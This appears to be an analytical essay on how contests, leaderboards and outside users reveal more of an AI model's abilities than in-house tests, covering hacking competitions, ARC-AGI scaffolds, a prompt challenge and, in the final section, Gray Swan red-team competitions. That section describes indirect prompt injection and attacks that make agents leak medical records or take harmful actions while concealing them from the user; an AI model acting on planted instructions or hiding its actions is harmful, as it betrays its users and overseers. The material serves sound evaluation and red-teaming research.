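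CAI's final rank also doesn't show where it would have finished if it had kept running. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report in *Cybersecurity AI*, the company's own account of its contests, that they ran CAI for only three hours in each of the Palisade events. At Cyber Apocalypse, it was 22nd when they stopped it and fell to 859th as people kept working for days.

A team's percentile rank also depends on who enters. In the same spring, Claude placed 297th of 10,460 teams at PicoCTF, a contest for high-school students, but solved no challenges at PlaidCTF or the DEF CON qualifier, which attract some of the best players in the world. About 70 percent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved none.

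### Who came, and for how much

Palisade recorded how it found its entrants for the first contest.

| Group | Invited | Accepted | Came forward uninvited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startups selling AI for offensive security | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Researchers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Frontier developers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Individuals | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov had expected the startups to want the publicity of beating human hackers, but none of the nine accepted, and most did not answer. Petrov and Volkov suspect that such companies either serve particular customers and do not need public proof, or already have it from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws.

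The money was probably too small to change their minds. In an earlier paper, *CAI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) put their prize at $750, or $1.50 an hour for about 500 hours of design work. Alias Robotics was presumably building the framework anyway, so the contest got the use of an existing product for almost nothing. That supports the claim that bounties are cheap, but it also means that a small bounty reveals what people have already built and may not cause anyone to try harder.

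Because the startups did not take part, the result is a weaker guide to the most the field could do at the time. If the companies with the best private tools stayed away, an open contest's top score is only a lower bound, like an in-house score.

### The one-hour time horizon

Agents had nearly solved the first contest, so its results could not show where their ability ran out. Cyber Apocalypse was hard enough for Petrov and Volkov to estimate a time horizon, using a method that METR had developed for software tasks. The method assumes that an agent's chance of success falls as the time a person needs for the task rises, and fits a curve of the form

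$$P(\text{solved}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half. If $h$ is one hour and $\beta$ happens to be 1, the agent solves 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks.

For $t$ they used the median of participants' times in Hack The Box's records, measured from first opening a challenge (by downloading its files or starting its server) to submitting the flag. The horizon was roughly one hour. The study's abstract says agents can "reliably" solve challenges of that length, but agents fail half the time at the horizon.

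The human times are rough. They include time a player spends sleeping, eating or working on other challenges, which makes tasks look longer than they are, but several team members may share a task, which makes it look shorter. Only teams that submit a flag have a finishing time, so the figures for the hardest challenges come from unusually good teams and understate the time an ordinary team would need.

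It is also unclear whose effort the one-hour figure measures. Petrov and Volkov describe it as the effort of a median participant, but their main graph takes its times from the top 1 percent of teams. They recalculated the horizon for several definitions of an expert and found that it stayed within the same order of magnitude. That is reassuring for a rough figure, but an order of magnitude can span 20 minutes to three hours.

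The AI teams failed challenges for reasons other than length. CAI stopped after three hours, and Palisade's agents could not interact with remote machines, which about two thirds of the challenges required. Both lower the estimate, so one hour is best read as a low figure for the agents of March 2025.

### How much of this the crowd explains

Petrov and Volkov write that the AI teams in the first contest significantly exceeded their expectations, and they credit crowdsourcing. But those expectations were based on the agent React&Plan, which also exceeded them, solving 14 of 20 challenges when Palisade had planned for about 10. An agent with a true success rate of one half would solve 14 or more only about 6 percent of the time, so the forecast was probably too low even for React&Plan.

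Palisade also reached the top score without outsiders' help. It solved 19 challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, adding only a prompt about CTFs. One individual got the same score after 17 hours of design work, and Alias Robotics did so after about 500 hours.

In Palisade's defense, it did not know this in advance. The agent it had published and tested was React&Plan, and if it had reported that agent's 14 as the best AI could do, it would have missed five challenges that an ordinary commercial product could solve. The contest was also too easy to show what 500 hours of work had achieved, since an agent that solves 19 of 20 challenges has almost no room to pull ahead. These points show that evaluators should try the obvious commercial agent before trusting their own, but they don't show that a crowd finds more than a competent team would.

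The Cyber Apocalypse results look better for crowdsourcing, because the only outside entrant solved 20 of the 62 challenges and Palisade's best agent solved five. Palisade attributes its poor result to the remote machines, which its agents were not designed for. METR would call such a failure spurious, and a careful team would have fixed it. But every team has blind spots of this kind and is badly placed to see them. An evaluator who had published "5 of 62" would have understated the state of the art by a factor of four. The outside entry was enough to prevent that, but since there was only one, the result supports getting a second opinion more than using a crowd.

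In both contests, entrants also chose their own models, and the published standings list agents without saying which model each one used, so nobody can separate better elicitation from a better model. This hardly matters to a government that wants to know what hackers can do now with the models on sale, since hackers choose their models too. But a developer deciding whether its new model is safe to release needs $C - B$ for that model, which neither contest measured.

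### A contest that would isolate the crowd's contribution

In the notation used earlier, let team 0 be the in-house team and let $i$ run over the contestants. The crowd's contribution is

$$G = \max_i S(M, T, s_i, b, a, h_i) - S(M, T, s_0, b, a, h_0)$$

The two terms must use the same model $M$, tasks $T$, budget $b$ and access $a$, and may differ only in the scaffold and the human effort.

To measure how much more outside teams can get from a model than an in-house team, organisers would choose one version of one model and supply the access themselves. They would cap spending on each challenge and count every attempt against the cap. Before the contest opened, the in-house team would submit its finished agent, so that it could not improve the agent after seeing what others did, and declare the agent's score on practice tasks. All the agents would then face unpublished challenges. Because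 the best of many scores is partly luck, the organisers should rerun the winning agent and the in-house agent on a second set of unpublished challenges and use the difference between their scores on that set.

The number of challenges also matters. On 20 challenges, an agent with a true success rate of 50 percent will score from 8 to 12 in most runs, so a lead of two or three is weak evidence that one agent is better. The set also needs challenges that no entrant is likely to solve, or the leaders will tie, as they did in March 2025.

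Even with this design, a large $G$ may reflect only the extra labour if, say, 30 entrants spend 3,000 hours between them and the in-house team spends 100. Organisers could check by paying a second in-house team for as many extra hours as the prize money would buy. If that team closes most of the gap, the sponsor could hire more staff instead of running a contest. Otherwise, the variety of the entrants probably explains the gap.

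### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the US military's research agency, met several of these conditions. Teams built defensive programs that found flaws in real open-source software, proved that the flaws existed and repaired them. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, calls it the largest competition so far for building fully autonomous systems of this kind. The rules strictly prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. It reports that the top three teams won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, which together is more than a thousand times Palisade's pool.

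According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, the systems could use the internet during the rounds only to reach approved commercial models and the resources needed to build them. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every finalist $50,000 in model credits, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, published by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the contest. Each team therefore began with similar access to models.

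DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that in the final round the systems found 54 of 70 known flaws (77 percent) and repaired 43 (61 percent). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's results page gives the rates as 86 and 68 percent, which match the same counts out of 63 flaws, so the organisers probably removed seven flaws from the total later. At the semifinals in August 2024, the systems had found 37 percent of the flaws and repaired 25 percent.

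That rise does not measure elicitation, because in the year between the rounds models improved, the tasks changed and the finalists rebuilt their systems. Teams could also mix models and combine them with older methods such as fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until it crashes. The finalists' systems spent $359,000 in the final, of which only $82,000 went on language models, and each successful task cost about $152. The contest shows what well-funded teams can build around models.

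*ATLANTIS* reports that finalists had to publish their systems' source code. This rule would be worth copying because it lets researchers run every entry with the same model afterwards and measure the effect of the scaffold alone.

### Four agents on the same models

A university contest came closer to the controlled design. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran a 24-hour campus event, described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, with 17 challenges that its organisers had written for it with a security firm. Of the 95 participants, 41 joined a study in which they could use an AI assistant. Alongside the contest, the researchers ran four autonomous agents on the same challenges, each with the same three Claude models.

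An agent had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a higher spending cap each time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the caps were $3, $5 and $10. The table shows the number of challenges solved out of 17.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security agent | 12 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| NYU agent (from a CTF benchmark) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench agent (from a CTF benchmark) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

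With Sonnet 4.5, scores ranged from 3 to 12 depending on the agent, a gap of 53 percentage points under the same caps. With Haiku 3.5, an old and much weaker model, the agents did almost equally badly. Tang and colleagues attribute the difference to planning and tools. The two leading agents could run any command and install what they needed, while the benchmark agents had a fixed set of tools that did not suit, for example, a website requiring several steps.

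Whether these results favour crowdsourcing depends on which in-house agent they are compared with. A team using the Cybench agent would have solved a quarter as many challenges as the best agent. A team using Claude Code would have solved one fewer than the best agent, a difference that could be due to chance with only 17 challenges. The same thing happened at Palisade's first contest.

The best agent earned 4,900 of 7,700 points for about $95 in model fees, enough for second place among the human teams. Those teams had an AI assistant that used the same Claude models, but most of them still did worse than the stronger agents. The researchers concluded from 2,299 chat messages that the players often limited what the assistant could achieve. Under time pressure, they handed it whole tasks with poor instructions, and novices tended to repeat a prompt in the hope of a better answer. A crowd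 of unskilled users can therefore get less out of a model than one well-designed agent does.

After the contest, the developers of the proprietary agent gave it occasional hints on the five challenges it had failed, and it solved two more. That would have raised its score to 5,700 points, enough to win. On one challenge, a person stopped the agent from trying to open a program on a machine without a display, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and told it to read more of the code. Evaluators should fix faults in the test setup like the blocked file. The other two interventions were hints specific to that task, and METR would not credit the model with a success that needed them.

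The researchers picked the agents themselves, so the design still lacked an open competition to improve them and a declared in-house score to beat. They timed the agents by adding up running time, which is fair for comparing effort but does not reproduce a live race.

### Contests since late 2025

A later contest with a larger prize drew more AI teams. In November 2025, Hack The Box held NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes the prize as $50,000 in AI credits for the top three AI teams. The contest registered 1,337 human-only teams and 156 AI-agent teams, many more AI teams than Palisade had attracted eight months earlier. Agents had also become easier to build in the meantime, which may explain some of the increase.

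CAI won the AI track with 41 of 45 flags (some challenges had more than one). 0ca, who entered alone, came fifth with 38, using the commercial agents Claude Code and Codex. 0ca solved nothing by hand but encouraged the agents to try something new when they gave up, which a script could also do. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute CAI's victory to its architecture, but CAI also uses the company's own model, which may account for some of its three-flag lead over 0ca.

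One human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). Across the whole field, AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate. The ratio was only 1.69 among the top 5 percent of each group, because a full field of human teams includes many beginners. The AI teams were not fully autonomous, since people supervised them (Help Net Security, *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*).

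By 2026 it was hard to find a hacking competition with only human competitors. At Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Pogorelec found that 17 of the top 25 teams had registered AI agents. Fifteen teams solved every challenge, up from three the year before, but the challenges and the entrants had also changed. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) describes a consistently fast team that ran several models in parallel. The team used a small model for easy challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 for hard ones, while another model passed discoveries between them.

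An autonomous AI entrant competed for the first time in the finals of CODEGATE, a major South Korean hacking contest, in July 2026 and came 18th in the general division (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). 유 attributes the winners' success largely to how they combined several AI models. The AI entrant therefore lost to people using AI, so its rank is weak evidence of how it would do against people working without AI.

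This undermines one of the main attractions of Palisade's proposal. kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead*, an essay by a former top player, argues that agents now solve so much at open contests that the scoreboard is no longer meaningful. A sponsor who wants to know an AI's percentile among human teams now has to keep those teams from using AI, for example by holding a supervised event on site. New challenges may also become scarcer. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security firm OtterSec, warns that people have little reason to write challenges when contestants simply pass them to a model. Bounties would then have to pay for the challenges as well as the prizes.

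### What current models can do

AI models have since far exceeded the one-hour horizon of March 2025. AISI's 2026 estimate is 14 hours, with 50 million tokens per task and a required success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. The ratio between the two figures is not a growth rate, because the task suites and human baselines differ. AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time replaced a November 2025 estimate of eight months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the newest models then beat the faster trend too.

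Solve rates above 80 percent are now common on the leaderboards of established hacking benchmarks such as NYU CTF and Cybench, according to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese report on 466 matches between security agents. Such matches have no fixed ceiling, because the opponents improve too. In 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues called for a similar change, from puzzles to contests in which teams attack and defend live systems.

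Harder tests still show differences between models. The security company Irregular built its FrontierCyber suite from real systems, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the suite's 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. After Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, AISI built a harder one. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2 December 2026) reports that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have both beaten it. A bounty on 20 puzzles like those of March 2025 would now end in a tie for first place, whatever the contestants added to the models.

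## Open leaderboards and prompt competitions

Palisade's hacking contests ranked AI agents against people, but nobody had recorded what each entrant's model could do in a default setup. An open leaderboard can provide that baseline. The organiser publishes a set of tasks and tests models on similar ones in a simple, fixed setup, and anyone can then submit a prompt or scaffold that does better. When an entry uses the same model and tasks as the official test, which few do, the difference between the two scores is an elicitation gap.

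### Puzzles and games without instructions

The main example is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024. The first version, from 2019, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but requires more reasoning steps.

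ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its prize competition.

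The foundation defines the scoring in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Suppose the median person who completes a level needs $h$ actions and the model needs $a$. The model's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap of 115 percent. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25 percent. ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times the human count, where the score would be 4 percent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, a model that plays the first four levels at human efficiency and never finishes the fifth gets 67 percent.

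Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking and running code don't add to the action count. This favours a scaffold that has the model write a simulation of the game and try moves there before making them in the game.

ARC Prize describes the games as 100 percent solvable by humans, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. In the data accompanying ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts on the public set. A system that scores 100 percent therefore does better than most first-time players.

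On the official leaderboard, every model originally got the same short prompt and no tools. The foundation wants to measure the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system built for these games, so it bars scaffolds (which it calls harnesses) if their designers knew the test games or tailored the scaffolds to games of this kind. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argues that a generally intelligent machine should manage without such help because ordinary people can.

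### Thousands of programs per puzzle

In June 2024, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published one of the best-known scaffold results, using GPT-4o, which is now obsolete. He reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the model had solved half of the public test puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI. He had it write around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each a guess at the rule, and chose among them by checking whether they gave the right output on the puzzle's worked examples. He also showed the model samples of careful step-by-step reasoning and had it revise some of its programs.

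The method scored 43 percent on hidden puzzles with 2,048 programs per puzzle, at a cost that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists as $40,000. GPT-4o did much worse when it answered directly. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5*, by Berman, put the best language models at 18 percent in December 2024. GPT-4o's direct score was presumably no higher, which would mean the scaffold added at least 25 points. Berman's scaffold, which used earlier programs to produce better ones, scored 53.6 percent for $2,900, but with a different model.

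These methods depend on the worked examples, which let a program test each guess automatically. ARC Prize observed that accuracy keeps rising with the logarithm of computing effort when there is an external check like this. But Greenblatt, not GPT-4o, saw that the puzzles could be solved this way. Critics objected that the result showed more about what a person could design around the model than about what the model could do.

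### From below 1 percent to 100 percent

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best official score on the semi-private games, at 0.5 percent. The other three models listed scored 0.1 to 0.4 percent. ARC Prize lists scaffolds on a separate community leaderboard, where scores rose quickly. All the entries below played the 25 public games.

| Date | Entry | Approach | Score | Cost |
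|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Read-Grep-Bash Agent | searches its game logs with Python | 50.2% | – |
| 4 May | DreamTeam | six agents build a shared simulation | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| 15 May | OpenClaw | general agent with memory and code | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| 18 May | Vision - Continual Learning v1 | keeps what it learned from earlier games | 63.1% | $4,788 |
| 9 July | NOOA | writes reusable simulation code | 85.1% | $332 |
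| 15 July | baseline1 | checks its simulation, then plans in it | 99.0% | $400 |
| 19 July | Retrodict | tests each rule on past moves before acting | 99.9% | $654 |
| 29 July | Tycho | can delegate building a tested simulation | 100.0% | $2,986 |

Extra spending doesn't explain the rise. Three of the people behind DreamTeam also worked on NOOA, which scored more than twice as high two months later at about a fiftieth of the cost.

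The official and community scores come from different games, so the difference between 0.5 and 100 doesn't measure an elicitation gap. The leaderboard also doesn't name the models behind most entries, and some of the July entries may have used models that did not exist in March. Entrants report their own scores, which ARC Prize doesn't normally verify.

No one can correct for the difference between the sets of games either, because ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. In April it described the public games as materially easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones.

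A prize competition on Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, used hidden games. ARC Prize awarded a first milestone prize of $37,500 for the best open-source entries up to 30 June. All three winners used small open models, with 27 or 31 billion parameters. Two of them found that simpler scaffolds worked better. First-placed Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made its model play worse. Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad, who came third, built a system that proposed several moves and chose between them, but it scored best with those features switched off. Murad also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the competition score.

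### One model under two harnesses

The best like-for-like comparison comes from ARC Prize itself, which tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two harnesses (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compact the history when it gets long.

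| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

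ARC Prize's headline comparison is 62.7 percent with the Standard harness against 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, but those scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 36 to 81 points. The individual scores are rough, since ARC Prize runs each test only once, and with the Standard harness the model did worse at low effort than with no reasoning. But the gap is too large and consistent to be noise. The higher scores also cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens because the model could build on its earlier reasoning.

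The Provider Adapter contains no hints about the games, so a designer's knowledge of them can't explain this gap. Crowdsourcing doesn't explain it either, because OpenAI had built the features for its own model. An evaluator who reported only the Standard score would have badly underestimated what a paying customer could get from Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

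Budget rules could also have hidden the gap. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each semi-private run to $10,000, and every run in the table cost more than that.

### Knowledge built into a scaffold

Community entries are harder to interpret because a scaffold can contain its author's knowledge of the tasks. ARC Prize built an extreme example to demonstrate this, the "Human Intelligence Harness", which scores 95.3 percent on the public games. It apparently does so by replaying moves that people had recorded, so its score is not evidence of what any model can do.

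Most scaffolds are much harder to classify. Symbolica, an AI company, built one in which a lead agent delegates play to helpers that report back in short summaries. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, the user lairv passed on the developers' claim that the scaffold wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told readers to look at the prompts.

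How much it matters that a scaffold contains its author's knowledge depends on the purpose of the test. If someone publishes a scaffold for a dangerous task, anyone can download it, so the whole gain counts when evaluators judge the risk of misuse for that task. If evaluators want to know how well the model would do on tasks for which nobody has built a scaffold, only the part of the gain that carries over counts. Researchers can estimate that part by running the same scaffold on other tasks or with another model.

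Hidden tasks are the most direct check on whether a method works beyond the public ones. A replay program gains about 95 points on the public games and nothing on the hidden ones. Greenblatt's method scored only 7 points lower on hidden puzzles than on public ones, and part of that drop may be because it wrote fewer programs for the hidden puzzles. It took first place on the hidden puzzles, ahead of entries that had beaten it on the public ones, probably because their designers had fitted them too closely to the public puzzles.

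ARC Prize verifies only a few community entries. It audits their code, runs it on semi-private tasks and, for ARC-AGI-3, accepts the score if it is within 15 points of the public one. Testing on hidden games would not expose an entry's use of general advice about how ARC games tend to work, because that advice would help on those games too.

ARC Prize concludes that a scaffold's performance on games its designers have seen doesn't translate to unseen ones, but its own evidence only partly supports this. Researchers at Duke University built a scaffold while working on three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on the full public set with Claude Opus 4.6. The score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of a game called TR87 and stayed at 0 on another game, BP35. Neither game was among the three, so the scaffold carried over to one new game and failed on another. BP35 is also hard for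 people, and only 2 of 14 testers finished it.

Researchers can test whether a scaffold relies on advice about one type of task by running it on other benchmarks. *Schema* (2026) does this, evaluating one system on ARC-AGI-3 and two other benchmarks. Academics generally can't get the hidden ARC games, but they can run this check without the foundation's help. A failure to transfer is ambiguous because the other benchmark may need different tools.

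Researchers can also run the same scaffold with a weaker model. If the score barely falls, the scaffold accounts for most of it. In the university hacking contest, the best agent did far worse with the oldest model, so the agent did not contain the solutions. When a task needs both a good scaffold and a strong model, this check can't measure how much each contributed.

### A $10,000 prize for a prompt

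A prompt competition is simpler to interpret, because entrants can change only the text they give the model. In April 2024, the programmer Victor Taelin's *A::B Prompting Challenge* offered $10,000 to anyone who could disprove his claim that GPTs "will never be able to perform long symbolic manipulations". He used "GPTs" to mean all models built on the transformer architecture. The models involved are now obsolete.

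The puzzle, which Taelin set out in *GPTs dumb*, uses four tokens: A#, #A, B# and #B. When two neighbouring tokens have their # signs facing each other, the solver has to delete both if their letters match and swap them if their letters differ. For example, B# A# #B #A B# becomes B# #B A# #A B#, then A# #A B#, and finally B#.

Taelin first gave an example with seven tokens, then admitted that models could solve puzzles of that length and set the challenge at twelve. Entrants could write a prompt of up to 8,000 tokens for any public GPT-style model, but could not fine-tune the model or let it run code. By the deadline, they had to post a cryptographic fingerprint of their prompt so they could later prove they hadn't changed it.

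To win, a prompt had to solve at least 45 of 50 random puzzles. A prompt that solves 80 percent of puzzles on average would pass only about 5 percent of the time. *Anime pfp anon eclipses $10k A::B prompting challenge*, from the newsletter Smol AI, reports that success rates rose from 10 percent to over 90 percent within 48 hours. The first figure is for the best models at the time and the second is for a model of the entrant's choice, so the difference only roughly measures the elicitation gap. Taelin accepted that an entrant called Bob had beaten the challenge.

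The winning entry could tell the model exactly how to solve the puzzle. Under METR's guidelines, the model would still count as having the ability, because the same prompt worked on every random puzzle. But the ability is to carry out a long procedure without slips, which a model can have without being able to devise the procedure. While the contest was still open, Taelin wrote that a win would not show that GPTs could solve the problem in general, and predicted that none would solve 20-token puzzles without running code.

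Taelin offered another $2,500 for the cheapest prompt that solved 10 of 12 puzzles. An entrant called choltha won with a prompt based mainly on someone else's. It cost $2.76 to run on all 12 puzzles at the prices of Anthropic's largest model. Choltha had also tried Claude Sonnet, a smaller and weaker model, but it made too many mistakes even with a full explanation.

### Discoveries by users after release

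Some users discover model abilities outside contests. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had been public for about six weeks at the time of the announcement.

The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that move points around in space. If such a function's Jacobian determinant is a constant other than zero, the function can be reversed near any point. According to the conjecture, it can then be reversed everywhere. Alpöge's function, in three dimensions, has a determinant of −2 but sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed everywhere.

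The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but was highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. About 1,300 terms have to cancel, far more than the number of free coefficients. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026).

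It is much less clear how much Alpöge contributed. He works at Anthropic, and Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that he has spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, had suggested the question. As of July, Alpöge had not published his prompts or the model's output, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. In September, van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, still found it unclear how Alpöge had arrived at the example.

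Nobody measured a baseline either. Without knowing how Fable does on the problem with a plain prompt, or how many attempts and tokens Alpöge used, nobody can tell whether he closed a large elicitation gap or asked a question the model could already answer.

Users documented their own contributions better in two other cases. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro that the Jacobian conjecture was false and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample. The model found one with no further help. After seeing it, Fable found a smaller one. The prompt was short but contained a valuable hint, which nobody could have given the model before Alpöge's discovery.

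The other user was Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he solved one of Paul Erdős's problems with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Price had no scaffold and little expertise to add, so more skilled elicitation can't explain his success. Evaluators could have missed this ability because the problem wasn't in their test set. Large numbers of users can reveal such abilities by trying many more tasks than any evaluator would.

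## Red-team crowds: what outsiders can get past a model's safeguards

A red-team crowd tries to make a model do something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse, whereas people in the hacking and puzzle contests tried to get a model to do well at something it was willing to attempt. The red-team result measures accessible ability, which is the most outsiders can get from the public product on forbidden tasks. Underlying ability is the most anyone could get from a helpful-only version on the same tasks. In the notation used earlier, the two differ only in the access $a$.

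Suppose evaluators give two models the same 100 hazardous tasks (the numbers are invented):

| Model | Tasks solved by the helpful-only version | Tasks a crowd gets past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and well guarded | 90 | 3 |
| Weak and badly guarded | 20 | 18 |

By the crowd's results, the weak model is six times as dangerous as the strong one, which fairly describes what customers could do with each model today. But nobody will ever get more than 20 tasks out of the weak model, while a thief with the strong model's weights could get 90. The crowd's count of 3 tasks for the strong model could also jump if someone found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on every task.

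Some red-team contests reveal almost nothing about what a model can do, because the forbidden act is easy. In one scenario from a competition described below, participants try to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read. Any model that can manage email can do that, so a success shows only that an outsider can take control of the assistant.

### How a competition works

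Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the best-documented competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 and was sponsored by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. The models attacked in that competition are now obsolete.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios. Each gave an AI agent simulated tools and rules to follow, and participants tried to make the agent commit a particular violation, such as disclosing another patient's medical records. The agents ran on 22 models, some unreleased, and the organisers hid the names of all of them. New scenarios appeared in four weekly waves. Participants saw the agent's reply immediately and could try again as often as they liked. An automated judge ruled on each claimed success, and human experts from AISI handled difficult appeals. The $171,800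 prize pool rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to break a model.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants broke every model in every scenario.

Those totals imply a success rate of 3.4 percent, but the paper reports an average of 12.7 percent. Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably include several attempts. The rate was 5.7 percent when participants talked to the agent directly and 27.1 percent for indirect prompt injection, in which they planted instructions in material the agent would read. OpenAI's o3 was added to the contest late, when participants had already practiced on other models for weeks, and Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it.

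### 464 people against 13 models

Gray Swan's next large study dealt only with indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition held in late 2025, with $40,000 in prizes. In its 41 scenarios, agents used business and household tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. The organisers treated four scenarios as a trial and left them out of the results for individual models.

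An attack counted only if the agent took the specified harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 for concealment and sometimes other criteria, with a pass mark of 7. The organisers chose that mark based on earlier contests and did not adjust it using results from this one.

Each participant saw the models under a different set of random names. The website listed the names alphabetically and preselected the first, so even people who kept the default got a random model. The organisers deleted exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario, but a copy with one word changed still counted as a new attempt.

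After this clean-up, the data covered 271,588 attempts by 464 participants, who submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. That is 3.2 percent of attempts, or 12.8 percent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate success rates per attempt, which range from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates had little to do with capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but attacks on Kimi succeeded only 4.8 percent of the time. More capable models were slightly harder to break overall, but the correlation could be due to chance ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). The pattern was clearer within Anthropic's family, where the rate was 1.3 percent for Haiku 4.5, 1.0 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues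 conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

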